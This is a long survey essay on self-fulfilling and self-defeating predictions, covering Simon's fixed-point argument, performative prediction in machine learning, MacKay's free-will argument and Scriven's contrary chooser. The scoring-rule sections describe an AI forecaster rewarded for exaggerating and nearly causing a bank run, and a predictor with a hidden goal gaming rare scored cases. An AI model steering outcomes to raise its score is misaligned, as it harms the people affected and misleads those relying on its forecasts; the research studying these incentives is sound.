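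*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations back to the 1954 results. Rational expectations is the assumption that people in an economy forecast it as well as the economist's own model does. Simon and Modigliani were both critical of that assumption. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

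### When the response jumps

Suppose that 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, 5% of all voters, will abandon her if a forecast shows her winning, perhaps because they only wanted to scare her opponent. She gets 47% after any forecast above 50%, and 52% after any other forecast. If the pollster forecasts a win she loses, and if he forecasts a defeat or a tie she wins, so no forecast is right. On the square, the curve is level at 0.52 for forecasts up to 0.5, then drops to 0.47 for higher ones. This drop takes the curve from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

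Scriven raised this kind of case against Simon, and considered such a jump highly plausible at times because the predicted winner changes at 50%. A correct forecast is still possible if the deserters are too few to change the actual winner. If the candidate loses only 1 point, they still get 51%, and a forecast of 51% comes true. The sociologist Richard Henshel went further in 1995. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, he thought continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 results would rarely apply.

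Simon's defenders could reply that voters don't all desert the candidate at the same forecast. Suppose the 5 points leave gradually as the forecast rises from 50% to 51%. The curve is then steep but continuous, and a forecast of 50.33% comes true. The theorem holds, but this doesn't help the pollster much. In that range, every tenth of a point he adds to the forecast lowers the candidate's result by half a point. If he publishes 50.5%, she gets 49.5% and loses. Ordinary polls have sampling errors of a few points, so he could hit 50.33% only by luck. He could safely announce a range of 47% to 52%, but it would be too wide to show who will win.

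### Votes come in whole numbers

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables for votes, which come in whole numbers. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in 1998, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon replied to Aubert and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The natural defence of his argument is that treating votes as continuous is an approximation that introduces little error in a large election.

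With 1,000 voters, 54.17% comes to 541.7 votes, which is not a whole number. But if the pollster forecasts 542 votes, the formula gives 541.6, which rounds to 542. More generally, some forecast is right to within one vote whenever raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote. As the forecast rises from 0 to the total number of votes, the result starts at least as high as the forecast and ends no higher than it. The gap between them changes by at most two votes each time the forecast rises by one, so it cannot go from positive to negative without coming within one vote of zero.

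If one member of a three-person committee always votes for a motion, another always votes against it, and the third votes against whichever side the forecast favours, every forecast of the winner will be wrong. The third member's vote decides the result, so this is the same problem as predicting a single contrary subject. Aubert was right that Simon's proof does not guarantee an exact forecast, but in an electorate of millions the error can be negligible. Scriven's jump of 5 points is a much more serious problem, and would be just as serious if votes were infinitely divisible.

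*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a better objection, that Simon's proof depends on an assumption mathematics can't settle. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which assumes that people's reactions to a forecast are continuous, and whether they are is an empirical question about how people behave.

### Retraining on the results

If the same election could be repeated, the pollster could find 54.17% without knowing the formula, by publishing each result as his next forecast. If he published 55%, she would get 54%. If he then published 54%, she would get 54.2%. Each forecast would be five times closer to 54.17% than the one before. Real elections don't repeat, but a video site can make new predictions every day. Engineers routinely retrain a model on recent data when its predictions stop matching it, even if the predictions themselves caused the change.

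In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues proposed a theory of this process, which they called performative prediction. A model has parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters. Standard machine learning assumes that *D* is the same whatever *θ* is. Perdomo and colleagues instead call *D* ε-sensitive if, for any two settings *θ* and *θ*′,

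*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ ε‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance you would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two settings. A small ε therefore means changing the model changes the data only a little.

At each round of retraining, engineers choose the parameters with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a single stable model if

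ε < γ/β.

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The distance to the stable model shrinks to at most εβ/γ of its previous size at each round. In the pollster's case ε is 0.2, and if his loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so his distance shrinks to a fifth each round.

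The steep version of Scriven's example has an ε of 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and retraining fails. A pollster who starts by publishing 52% sees the candidate get 47%. He then publishes 47%, she gets 52%, and he alternates between the two forecasts forever, although 50.33% would come true if he published it.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better overall by producing data that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. Their survey also covers generative models that learn partly from their own output. Researchers have proved that retraining these models settles if the share of such data is small enough.

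The sensitivity condition excludes some ordinary situations. School counsellors, for example, often give a pupil extra attention if a predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the pupil. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can still be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30%, say, happen about 30% of the time. A predictor that can choose partly at random among its forecasts can always get arbitrarily close to calibration, and can do so efficiently, however abruptly people react and without advance knowledge of their reaction. Its error after *n* observations is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

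Perdomo also shows that being right on average may be worth little. In his example, the probability of an event is *p* + 0.01 after any forecast *p* up to 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 after any higher forecast, so no single forecast matches the resulting probability. A predictor that publishes 0.5 half the time and a number very slightly above it the other half is right on average, because the errors cancel. But the event then has about a 50% chance of happening, and the average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as the worst fixed forecast in this example. If the predictor had always published 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

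### Choosing which forecast comes true

A predictor whose forecasts have effects can therefore reduce its errors in two ways, and rewarding it for accuracy rewards both. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, or fitting the world as it is, and steering, or pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

The usual way to reward accuracy is a scoring rule, a formula that awards points based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. One proper rule, the quadratic rule, gives a forecast of probability *p* a score of 2*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if the event happens, and 2(1 − *p*) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² if it doesn't. These rules were meant for forecasts that don't affect the outcome, such as weather forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate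 Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by John McCarthy states this assumption explicitly and that most later work also makes it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, investigate what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast *p*, the probability of a run is

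*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The second term vanishes when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. A predictor could publish any of them honestly, although the bank's customers would care a great deal which it chose. The quadratic rule gives these average scores:

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability after publication | Expected score |
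|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. A predictor that maximises its score will avoid 60%, because the outcome is then hard to predict, and it has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. But it can score higher than with any of these by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is 5.4 points too high, which lowers its score, but it also makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict, which raises its score by more. The scoring rule therefore rewards the predictor for exaggerating and for nearly guaranteeing a bank run, even if the predictor has no wish to harm the bank.

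Even when only one forecast would come true, a different forecast can score higher. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which any misreport lowers the expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never both comes true and scores highest. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

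They also prove that the error of the highest-scoring forecast is at most *L*ᶠ*L*ᴳ/γ. *L*ᶠ is the greatest rate at which the probabilities change with the forecast, *L*ᴳ is the greatest rate at which an honest forecaster's score rises as the outcome becomes more predictable, and γ measures how heavily the scoring rule penalizes inaccuracy. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes, such as an election with three candidates. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages it.

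A rule that makes the predictor honest may not make it choose the forecast that people would prefer. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a predictor only where only one forecast would come true and its consequences are acceptable. That makes it unsuitable for a bank run, which Palacio-Vera gives as an example of a situation where everybody does what they expect others to do. If such people fully believe the forecaster, he can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one is possible, because they will all expect what he announces.

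Developers can also use a training method that doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the outcome. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study a version in which each adjustment ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining and prediction markets also lead to forecasts that come true, or nearly do. But in the bank example, repeated retraining settles at a forecast of 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The predictor no longer has an incentive to cause a run, but an arbitrary first forecast can determine whether one is likely.

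### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to remove the predictor's incentive to influence readers. After the predictor makes its forecast, a random device occasionally (perhaps one time in a hundred) hides it from everyone until the event is over. The predictor is scored for accuracy in those cases and gets a fixed reward in all others. It can't gain by influencing readers, because its accuracy affects its reward only when nobody saw the forecast before the event ended.

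The drawback is that such a predictor forecasts what would happen if its prediction stayed private, but people read most of its predictions. For the candidate in the first example, it would forecast 55%, and she would get 54% once voters had read this. For Scriven's candidate, it would forecast 52%, and she would lose if that were published. Readers who understand the scheme can treat the number as an estimate of what would have happened without a forecast. This may be all that a campaign manager wants, but it doesn't much help somebody who needs to know who will win.

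The scheme also requires the predictor to optimize only its score. If it had somehow come to optimize for a particular winner as well, it could give up a little accuracy in the rare hidden cases to influence voters in all the others.

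## MacKay's observer with a complete account of a brain

In the 1950s Donald MacKay, a Scottish physicist who became a brain scientist, imagined an observer who knows every physical detail of a man's brain and can calculate what it will do next. MacKay argued that even this observer could not give the man a prediction of his choice that he would have to accept. He called such choices "logically indeterminate" and thought this left room for free will even if physical causes fix everything the brain does.

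The idea grew out of the Ratio Club, a small London group of scientists interested in the brain. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes MacKay's recollection of a puzzle he presented there in about 1952. In the puzzle, a device lets you watch any part of your own brain at work. If you point it at the part that handles vision, watching changes the activity you are trying to watch. A written report would avoid this problem unless it covered the part that stores your beliefs, because believing the report would then change what it describes. MacKay often compared this to the howl from a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

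### From the brain to the choice

MacKay's target was a familiar argument against free will, which Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, quotes from his 1960 paper in the journal *Mind*. If physical causes fix what my brain does, and my decisions can be read off from my brain, a fully informed observer could know my choice before I made it. I would then feel free only because I was ignorant of the facts. Some defenders of free will reply that quantum events make the brain unpredictable. MacKay thought this a mistake, because a random event in my brain would make me less responsible for what I did. He granted determinism for the sake of argument and denied that the conclusion followed. His reasoning between 1957 and 1960 went roughly like this:

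1. Suppose that physical causes fix everything that happens in a man's brain, and that any change in what he believes involves some change in the brain.
2. An observer who does not disturb him could then have a full and correct description of his brain, and derive the choice he will make.
3. If the man came to believe this description, his brain would change.
4. The description leaves out that change, so it would now be out of date, and the observer could no longer rely on the choice she derived from it.
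5. The man would therefore be wrong to believe the description, although the observer is right to believe it as long as she keeps it to herself.
6. The truth is what anyone would be right to believe. The description is therefore not a truth of which the man is ignorant, and he is right to believe that the choice is still his to make.

MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, gives the example of a man choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose the state of his brain indicates porridge. If the observer hands him a note that reads "You will choose porridge", she changes the brain state on which she based the prediction. He can then reconsider, and he may or may not choose porridge. The prediction can be perfectly accurate if she keeps the note in her pocket.

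### The claim to assent

MacKay judged whether a prediction is binding on the person it concerns by asking whether it has an "unconditional claim" to that person's assent. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, explains that a prediction has such a claim if accepting the theory and data behind it logically commits you to accepting the prediction. For example, anyone who accepts the astronomy must accept the date of the next eclipse. In a later exchange he simplified the test, saying that a prediction has a claim to a person's assent only if he would be correct to believe it and incorrect to disbelieve it.

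The table applies these questions to the forecast that the man will choose porridge.

| If he believes the forecast, he chooses | If he disbelieves it, he chooses | Right to believe it? | Wrong to disbelieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| porridge | porridge | yes | yes |
| porridge | prunes | yes | no |
| prunes | porridge | no | yes |
| prunes | prunes | no | no |

A forecast that a man will choose porridge has a claim to his assent only if he will choose it whatever he believes. MacKay calls such actions involuntary, and his example is a sneeze that has gone too far to stop. He calls an action voluntary if physical causes determine it but any prediction of it would become invalid once offered to the person. He calls physically undetermined actions spontaneous. He suspected that some random events occur in the brain and thought they might help bring new ideas to mind, but he did not think they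 made a choice free.

MacKay's argument does not require the man to want to prove the observer wrong, whereas Scriven's subject is trying to defeat the predictor. Even if the man would happily follow her forecast, he is not obliged to accept it if he would choose prunes when he disbelieved it.

A questioner named Major Hume raised the contrary case when MacKay gave the talk printed as *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). A physiologist might calculate that a man told to expect porridge will choose prunes "out of cussedness". The physiologist could then privately predict prunes and tell the man to expect porridge. MacKay replied that the physiologist could not claim that the man ought to believe this. The private prediction is correct, but it would stop being valid if the physiologist offered it to the man.

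### Allowing for the effect in advance

MacKay accepted that, for some parts of the brain, the observer can work out how her description will affect the man and adjust it before she gives it to him. Reading about his own breathing may excite him and speed it up, but she can allow for this and give him a description that matches the breathing it causes. MacKay denied that she could do the same for the part of the brain that takes in the description. He argued that, to allow for the effect there, she would need the man's brain to be already in the state that the description was about to produce.

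The argument is right about a description of the brain as it was before the man read it, because that description is out of date by the time he believes it. But it doesn't show that the observer can't describe the brain as it will be after the man believes the description, which is all that a prediction requires.

MacKay also argued that the observer would face an endless regress, because each correction for the prediction's effects would have effects of its own to correct for. He credited the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no predicting machine can fully predict its own future states. But an endless series of corrections can still lead to a definite answer, as the pollster's did. Fink makes this reply to both Popper and MacKay in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, suggesting that a prediction may already include its own effects and so remain true when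 the observer communicates it.

A prediction that stays true after the man hears it would be a fixed point. One exists if he goes along with what he hears or would have porridge in any case, but not if he always does the opposite. We cannot tell from the regress which kind of man he is, so MacKay was too quick to conclude that the observer could never safely announce what the man will choose.

The philosopher William Hasker proposed in 1978 that the observer could reach a close enough prediction by successive approximation. As Norman describes it, she first predicts what the man would do if she said nothing, then what he would do on hearing that prediction, and continues until another round makes no significant difference. This would not always work, since the corrections might grow or go back and forth. When it did, she could give the man an accurate prediction, including that he would believe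 it.

MacKay replied that such a prediction is true only if the man accepts it. Suppose the observer tells him, "You will believe this and choose porridge." If he believes her, he is right, but he would also be right to disbelieve her, because his disbelief would make part of the prediction false.

The same reasoning applies to any complete description of the man's beliefs, which must include whether he believes that description. If it includes his believing it, his disbelief would make it false, so he would not be wrong to disbelieve it. If it includes his not believing it, his belief would make it false, so he would be wrong to believe it. Either way, he is not obliged to accept it, however the observer adjusts it. This is the strongest form of MacKay's argument, and it does not depend on the regress.

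MacKay's argument also depends on asking what would happen if the man disbelieved a prediction that, under determinism, he is certain to believe. Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, points out that a fully deterministic prediction would already take account of whether the man will believe it. In Norman's account of Hasker's objection, the man could no more disbelieve it than turn into a toad. MacKay answered that he was asking whether the grounds for the prediction would be equally sound if the man believed it or disbelieved it, not whether he could disbelieve it.

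That answer preserves the test but conflicts with MacKay's definition of a free agent, which was partly that he could falsify any prediction of what he would choose if he knew of it. Coghill argues that a man who is bound to believe a correct prediction cannot do this, and regards the case as a strong counterexample to MacKay's original theory.

MacKay applied the same reasoning to conversation. If two people could each observe the other's brain, each would need a description of the other that included the other's description of them. He concluded that neither could completely describe the pair, though a third person who watched without taking part could. A predictor who talks to her subject therefore has to predict herself as well.

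### Is the secret prediction simply true?

MacKay held that the observer's secret prediction is "valid" for her but not "true", because the man would be wrong to believe it. The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that a statement can be true for everyone even if one person cannot consistently believe it. For example, Ann cannot believe "Ann is mistaken in thinking that the shop is open" while she still thinks the shop is open, but the statement may be true. MacKay replied that Ann has made an error which she can later admit, whereas the man at breakfast has made none. The two cases do differ in this way, but the difference does not show that the prediction about the man is untrue.

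Norman reports a further objection from Williams, that the obstacle is causal rather than logical. If an astrologer could really read the future in the stars, telling the man the prediction would not change the evidence for it. The prediction in MacKay's story fails because it is based on the state of the man's brain, which changes when he is told the prediction.

In 1971 another philosopher, J. W. N. Watkins, tried to replace MacKay's two points of view with a single conditional statement that everybody could accept. A simple version is "If nobody tells him, he will choose porridge." The man can believe this without making it false, because someone has now told him and the condition no longer holds. MacKay objected that adding conditions still leaves the choice undecided for the man himself. But MacKay also conceded, in a passage that Coghill quotes, that the man would be deluding himself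 if he thought he could falsify the distant observers' secret expectations. Nothing then seems to prevent those expectations from being true. The man's position is special because of what he can do with the prediction if somebody reveals it to him.

### The charge of a modal fallacy

Coghill accuses MacKay of a modal fallacy, a mistake in reasoning about necessity. For example, it is necessarily true that if Ann is a wife, she is married. But even if Ann is a wife, it does not follow that she is necessarily married, since she could have stayed single.

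Let *B* be the state of the man's brain and *A* the choice the observer derives from it. Coghill accepts that, in a deterministic world, it is necessary that if *B* then *A*, or □(*B* → *A*). Everyone, including the man, can accept this, because it concerns only what follows if his brain is in state *B*. Coghill thinks MacKay confuses it with *B* → □*A*, which would make the choice itself necessary once *B* had occurred.

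The charge may be unfair. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay adds that a prediction can rest on theory and data that no one is unconditionally obliged to accept. An eclipse is not necessary in every possible world, but anyone who accepts the astronomy must also accept the date it predicts. MacKay could have meant "inevitable" in this more modest sense.

Coghill's repair distinguishes two possible situations. If the observer stays silent, the man's brain is in state *B* and *A* follows. Everyone should accept *A* as the outcome of that situation. If she tells him, his brain is not in state *B*, and □(*B* → *A*) does not determine what he will do. Coghill concludes that both *A* and its opposite are then possible, so the man's future is open.

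This conclusion does not follow if determinism still holds. Once the man has heard the prediction, his brain is in a different state, and that state also leads to one particular choice. We can't work out that choice from the rule about *B*, but we could from another rule of the same kind. Coghill himself quotes the philosopher C. Stephen Evans, who wrote in 1979 that whether the man's beliefs change is determined, "and so is the resulting behaviour".

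### Does anything follow about freedom?

Landsberg and D. A. Evans (1970), in *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?*, consider an experiment in which a scientist tries to predict a subject's future brain state and tells him the prediction before the time it refers to. They compare the possible results with several definitions of free will and conclude that all agents in a mechanistic universe can have free will only on an "unreasonably weak" definition.

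There is some reason to agree with them. No complete description of a person's beliefs has a claim to his assent, even if he is an addict in the grip of a craving, so the lack of such a claim can't show that the addict's next dose is a free choice. MacKay could apply his test to the action alone. If the addict will take the drug whatever he believes, the prediction has a claim to his assent and the action counts as involuntary, which seems reasonable. But by the same test, a man who loathes prunes and would choose porridge whatever anyone told him also acts involuntarily. Coghill gives a similar example from his own life. Someone who observed his brain before a hotel breakfast could tell him that he would have the full English without beans, and he would believe it because he never has beans with it. Most people would still call his choice free.

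A computer program can also change when it receives a description of itself. Major Hume asked about this, and MacKay agreed that a programmer could reproduce the logic of the situation. But he said that computers handle only symbols of beliefs and that only persons believe anything, so the question of what is true for the computer does not arise. This keeps his conclusion about freedom from applying to machines, but it relies on a view about persons that the argument from prediction does not establish.

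Hasker's last objection was that MacKay's result is a tautology. A prediction of a man's beliefs that would be equally true whether or not he believed it is a contradiction in terms, so it is trivial that none exists. Only tautologies follow from a tautology, and "I am free" is not one. This seems to be a sound objection to any proof that people are free. But MacKay also had a more limited aim, which was to show that predictability does not make the feeling of freedom an illusion, and a trivial truth can expose a gap in an argument. His concession about secret predictions is a problem for that aim, since it allows that the observers know something about the choice that the man does not.

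Fink accepts that the man is ignorant in this way and builds his account of free will on that ignorance. He thinks that a decision is free if the person reaches it by weighing reasons without coercion or compulsion, and that nobody can deliberate while thinking of the answer as already known. On this account, an observer can know the outcome without making the choice less free. If she tells the man her prediction, he cannot deliberate while he has it in mind. Fink suggests that the man could resume once he was no longer thinking about it, though Fink admits that this might seem "a little schizophrenic".

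## Scriven's contrary chooser and the reply from computing limits

MacKay's observer could predict a man's breakfast correctly as long as she kept the prediction to herself. Scriven argued that for some choices even a secret prediction would fail, because the person choosing could work out the prediction himself and then do something else. He took MacKay's result to limit what the subject can believe, and his own to limit what the predictor can infer. He considered his own result stronger, but narrower because it applies only to subjects who want to escape prediction.

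Lewis and Richardson gave the main reply in 1966. They thought Scriven's proof worked only if the predictor and the subject could each do enough calculation to work out what the other would do. Later critics disagreed about whether the speed of calculation matters. That depends on whether the subject has to work out the prediction himself or is told it.

### The theorem

Suppose that a smuggler must drive a van across a border tonight by the north, middle or south road, and a customs officer wants to predict which. Scriven's theorem has three conditions:

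1. The smuggler chooses rationally among *n* options, where *n* is at least 2. He must take one of them, and he is able to take any of them.
2. He is contrary, meaning that he cares more about defeating the officer's prediction than about any difference between the roads.
3. He knows what information the officer has, and he can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

Scriven's second condition is *u* > max *ū*ᵢ − min *ū*ᵢ, where *ū*ᵢ is the value of option *i* to the smuggler if the officer predicts it, and *u* is the extra value of taking an option the officer did not predict. If the north, middle and south roads are worth 10, 7 and 4 to him when predicted, and escaping prediction adds 8, then even an unpredicted south road is worth 12, more than a predicted north road. This condition is stronger than the proof needs. With an extra value of only 4, the smuggler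 would still leave the north road for the middle one (7 + 4 = 11) if the officer predicted north, and he would prefer the north road if the officer predicted either of the others.

The proof is short. Let *I* be the officer's information.

1. Suppose *I* implies that the smuggler will take a particular road, say the north road, and that he really will take it.
2. The officer is rational and accepts *I*, so he predicts north.
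3. The smuggler also knows *I* and draws the same conclusion, so he knows that the officer predicts north.
4. He wants above all to defeat the prediction, so he takes another road.
5. This contradicts the supposition that he will take the north road.

Scriven concludes that *I* implies either a false prediction, in which case some of the information is wrong, or no prediction. In either case, the officer cannot infer the right road from *I*.

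Locking the prediction in a safe would not help, because the smuggler doesn't need to see it. Scriven also makes the stronger claim that the officer has nothing to put in the safe if his information implies no correct prediction: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

The officer can still succeed if he has information that the smuggler doesn't know he has. Suppose the middle road is closed and the customs file points to the north road. An informer tells the officer that the smuggler has read the file and believes the officer has no other information. The officer can then expect the smuggler to avoid the north road and take the south one. Scriven allows for such cases, but only if the smuggler has a mistaken belief about the officer's information and that belief points to a definite road.

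### Scriven's answers to objections

Scriven argues that the officer cannot predict a contrary smuggler just by knowing that he always does the opposite of what is predicted, because the officer's task is to name the road. If there are fifty roads, the officer learns very little by ruling out the north road. If there are only two, he learns which road to watch, but "south" is then his prediction, and the smuggler will avoid that road instead. Lewis and Richardson defend Scriven on this point. The officer can reverse himself as often as he likes, but the smuggler will reproduce and defeat any final prediction he settles on. Scriven's reply about percentages, that a contrary subject can change those too, applies equally to a smuggler who makes the trip every week.

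A second officer might watch both men and work out what will happen from the first officer's prediction and the smuggler's contrariness. Scriven replies that the second officer is in the same position as the first if the smuggler also wants to defeat him and knows what he knows. But he admits that a person with *n* options can defeat at most *n* − 1 predictors. If there are only two roads and the officers name different ones, the smuggler has to choose which officer to prove wrong, and the other will be right.

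An officer may also guess correctly, but Scriven doesn't count this as prediction, because a guesser has no reason to be confident. Suppose, though, that the officer acquires a mysterious device that names the right road in every trial. Its record is a good reason to trust it, so the record and the device's next reading become part of his information. If the smuggler has this information too, he will avoid whichever road the device names. The device must then start to fail because the trials showed that it worked. It can keep succeeding only while the smuggler has no access to it or to anything that gives the same readings.

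Scriven also considers the objection that he has just assumed a person can do the opposite of any prediction. Someone who knew everything about the smuggler might name a road that the smuggler could not help taking. Scriven proposes to test this on himself. Somebody who knows little about him announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have to say "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven has therefore almost certainly defied at least one announcement that an omniscient predictor would have made.

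This is good evidence about announced predictions. To extend it to secret ones, Scriven relies on his third condition, that he can always work out the prediction and announce it to himself. The experiment doesn't test whether anyone could meet that condition against an omniscient predictor.

Scriven applied the theorem to computers as well as people, since a programmer can give a contrary machine the same information the predictor has. He concluded that either physical determinism is false or it does not make every system predictable in principle. He did not think his argument disproved determinism, because exact laws might still explain a choice after it is made. He also inferred that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do, even if they learn to predict every physical device people use to make random choices.

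### Both sides have to finish

Suppose the officer realises that he can't reach a prediction and gives up. The smuggler might as well take the north road, which he likes best. But if the officer could count on that, he would predict north, and the smuggler would have to avoid that road. Scriven calls this situation "absolutely indeterminate". Yet each of these thoughts takes time, and both men have to stop reasoning at some point.

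Lewis and Richardson point out in reply that the officer's failure is interesting only if he is as good as a predictor could be. He must know all the relevant facts and laws, never make a mistake, and be able to do all the necessary calculations. If he fails because his computer is too slow, his failure shows only that he needs a better computer. Scriven says what the smuggler must be able to do, but never states these requirements for the officer.

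Both men could perhaps have perfect information and make no mistakes. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. To predict the smuggler, the officer has to work through the smuggler's reasoning, which includes an attempt to work through the officer's. Lewis and Richardson's "Compatibility Premise" is the assumption that some pair of amounts of calculation would let both men finish.

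Suppose that each man needs one step more than the other's total.

| Officer's steps | Smuggler's steps | Who can finish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | The officer, who needs 901 | The officer predicts the right road |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither, since each needs 1,001 | The officer has to guess |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | The smuggler, who needs 1,001 | The officer has to guess |

The officer and the smuggler can each finish only with more steps than the other has, so they can't both finish. Giving both faster computers would not change this, because with a million steps each, they would both still be one step short.

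The premise would hold if, for example, each man needed 10 steps plus half the other's total, because both could then finish with 20 steps. Lewis and Richardson compare the problem to an arms race, in which the number of weapons each country thinks it needs depends on how many the other has. Some pair of arsenals may satisfy both countries, but no pair will if each insists on having more than the other.

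The one-step rule is only an illustration, so it doesn't prove that the premise is false. Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and that they have a convincing reason to reject it because it leads to Scriven's conclusion. If prior causes fix the smuggler's choice, there is a better case for their view, which doesn't depend on whether Scriven's conclusion is acceptable. An officer who knows all those causes and makes no mistakes must be right if he finishes. But if the smuggler also finishes, he defeats the prediction, so the officer must be wrong. They therefore can't both finish, however many steps each would need.

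Scriven used the same contradiction to conclude that the officer's information implies no correct prediction. But if the officer knows everything that determines the choice, his information does imply which road the smuggler will take, so the false assumption must be that both men had enough time.

Lewis and Richardson still accept a weaker result, that any officer could meet a smuggler he can't predict. A better-equipped officer could still predict that smuggler, just as the 2,000-step predictor correctly predicted program A. The proof doesn't produce one smuggler whom no officer can predict, which is what they think Scriven wanted.

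One of Scriven's replies suggests that he might have accepted a weaker conclusion. A critic could say that a choice isn't really unpredictable if somebody who knew more could predict it. Scriven answers by comparing his theorem with Gödel's, which shows that certain systems always leave some formula unproved, however much logicians strengthen them, but doesn't identify one formula that no system can prove. Similarly, he writes, more knowledge about people will make new predictions possible, but each increase will leave other predictions impossible. Lewis and Richardson grant something similar about calculation rather than knowledge. But Scriven's claim hardly supports calling any particular person's choice unpredictable in principle, since the next increase in knowledge might be enough to predict it.

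### A smuggler with unlimited time

Scriven could try to avoid the premise by removing the smuggler's time limit. Lewis and Richardson imagine a subject who delays his choice until he has either reproduced the prediction or discovered that the predictor can't finish. However much the predictor can calculate, this subject can calculate more, so no finite amount of calculation is enough to predict him. They agree that he would be unpredictable in principle if he could exist.

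Lewis and Richardson argue that the smuggler's capacity to calculate could have any limit, however high, but could not be unlimited. If a smuggler can be unlimited, so can an officer. When two such men face each other, neither stops until he has finished. If one finished and stopped, the other would have only a finite amount of work left and would eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if the premise is false, neither man ever stops. An unlimited smuggler must therefore be able to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

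Turing's machines can run forever, but allowing endless calculation doesn't rescue Scriven's theorem. Scriven's smuggler must finish calculating before he chooses a road, so if he calculates forever, he never crosses the border. Lewis and Richardson note that, under such a deadline, a subject can calculate without limit only if there is no limit to his speed.

### What information implies and what a predictor can deduce

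Suppes read his comments on Scriven's argument at a philosophy meeting in May 1963, before Scriven's paper was in print, and published them as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Rummens and Cuypers cite him to support their objection to the phrase "essential unpredictability". They point out that a contrary subject's behaviour can remain fully determined, and conclude that nothing about it is essentially unpredictable.

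Scriven accepted that exact laws might explain the choice afterwards, so determinism alone is not an objection to his argument. Rummens and Cuypers raise a stronger objection to his proof. They agree that the officer can't predict the choice from his information, but deny that the information must therefore be false or imply nothing. Scriven treats "the information implies north" and "the officer predicts north" as the same thing, but information can imply something that nobody has deduced. Deducing it is a physical process in a brain or a computer, which takes time and can have effects of its own.

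Suppose a complete account of both men and their computers implies that the officer will run out of time, and that the smuggler will then take the north road because he likes it best. This involves no contradiction, because the officer never reaches a prediction of "north" for the smuggler to avoid. The information still implies the right answer, and a predictor whose calculations affected neither man could have deduced it. The argument needs Lewis and Richardson's missing premise at the same step, since an officer who lacks the time can't deduce everything his information implies.

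### Fixing the time of the prediction

Rummens and Cuypers nevertheless deny that the paradox has anything to do with how fast the two sides can calculate. They imagine the predictor and the subject responding to each other in turn. The officer secretly predicts south, the smuggler finds out and switches to north, the officer changes his prediction to north, and so on.

If each change of mind takes time, the officer's last prediction may be right or wrong, depending on how the two men and their computers work. Rummens and Cuypers concede that in this case, for each choice, some possible predictor could get it right. But they can still pair any given predictor with a faster subject, which shows that no predictor inside the world can predict everything in it.

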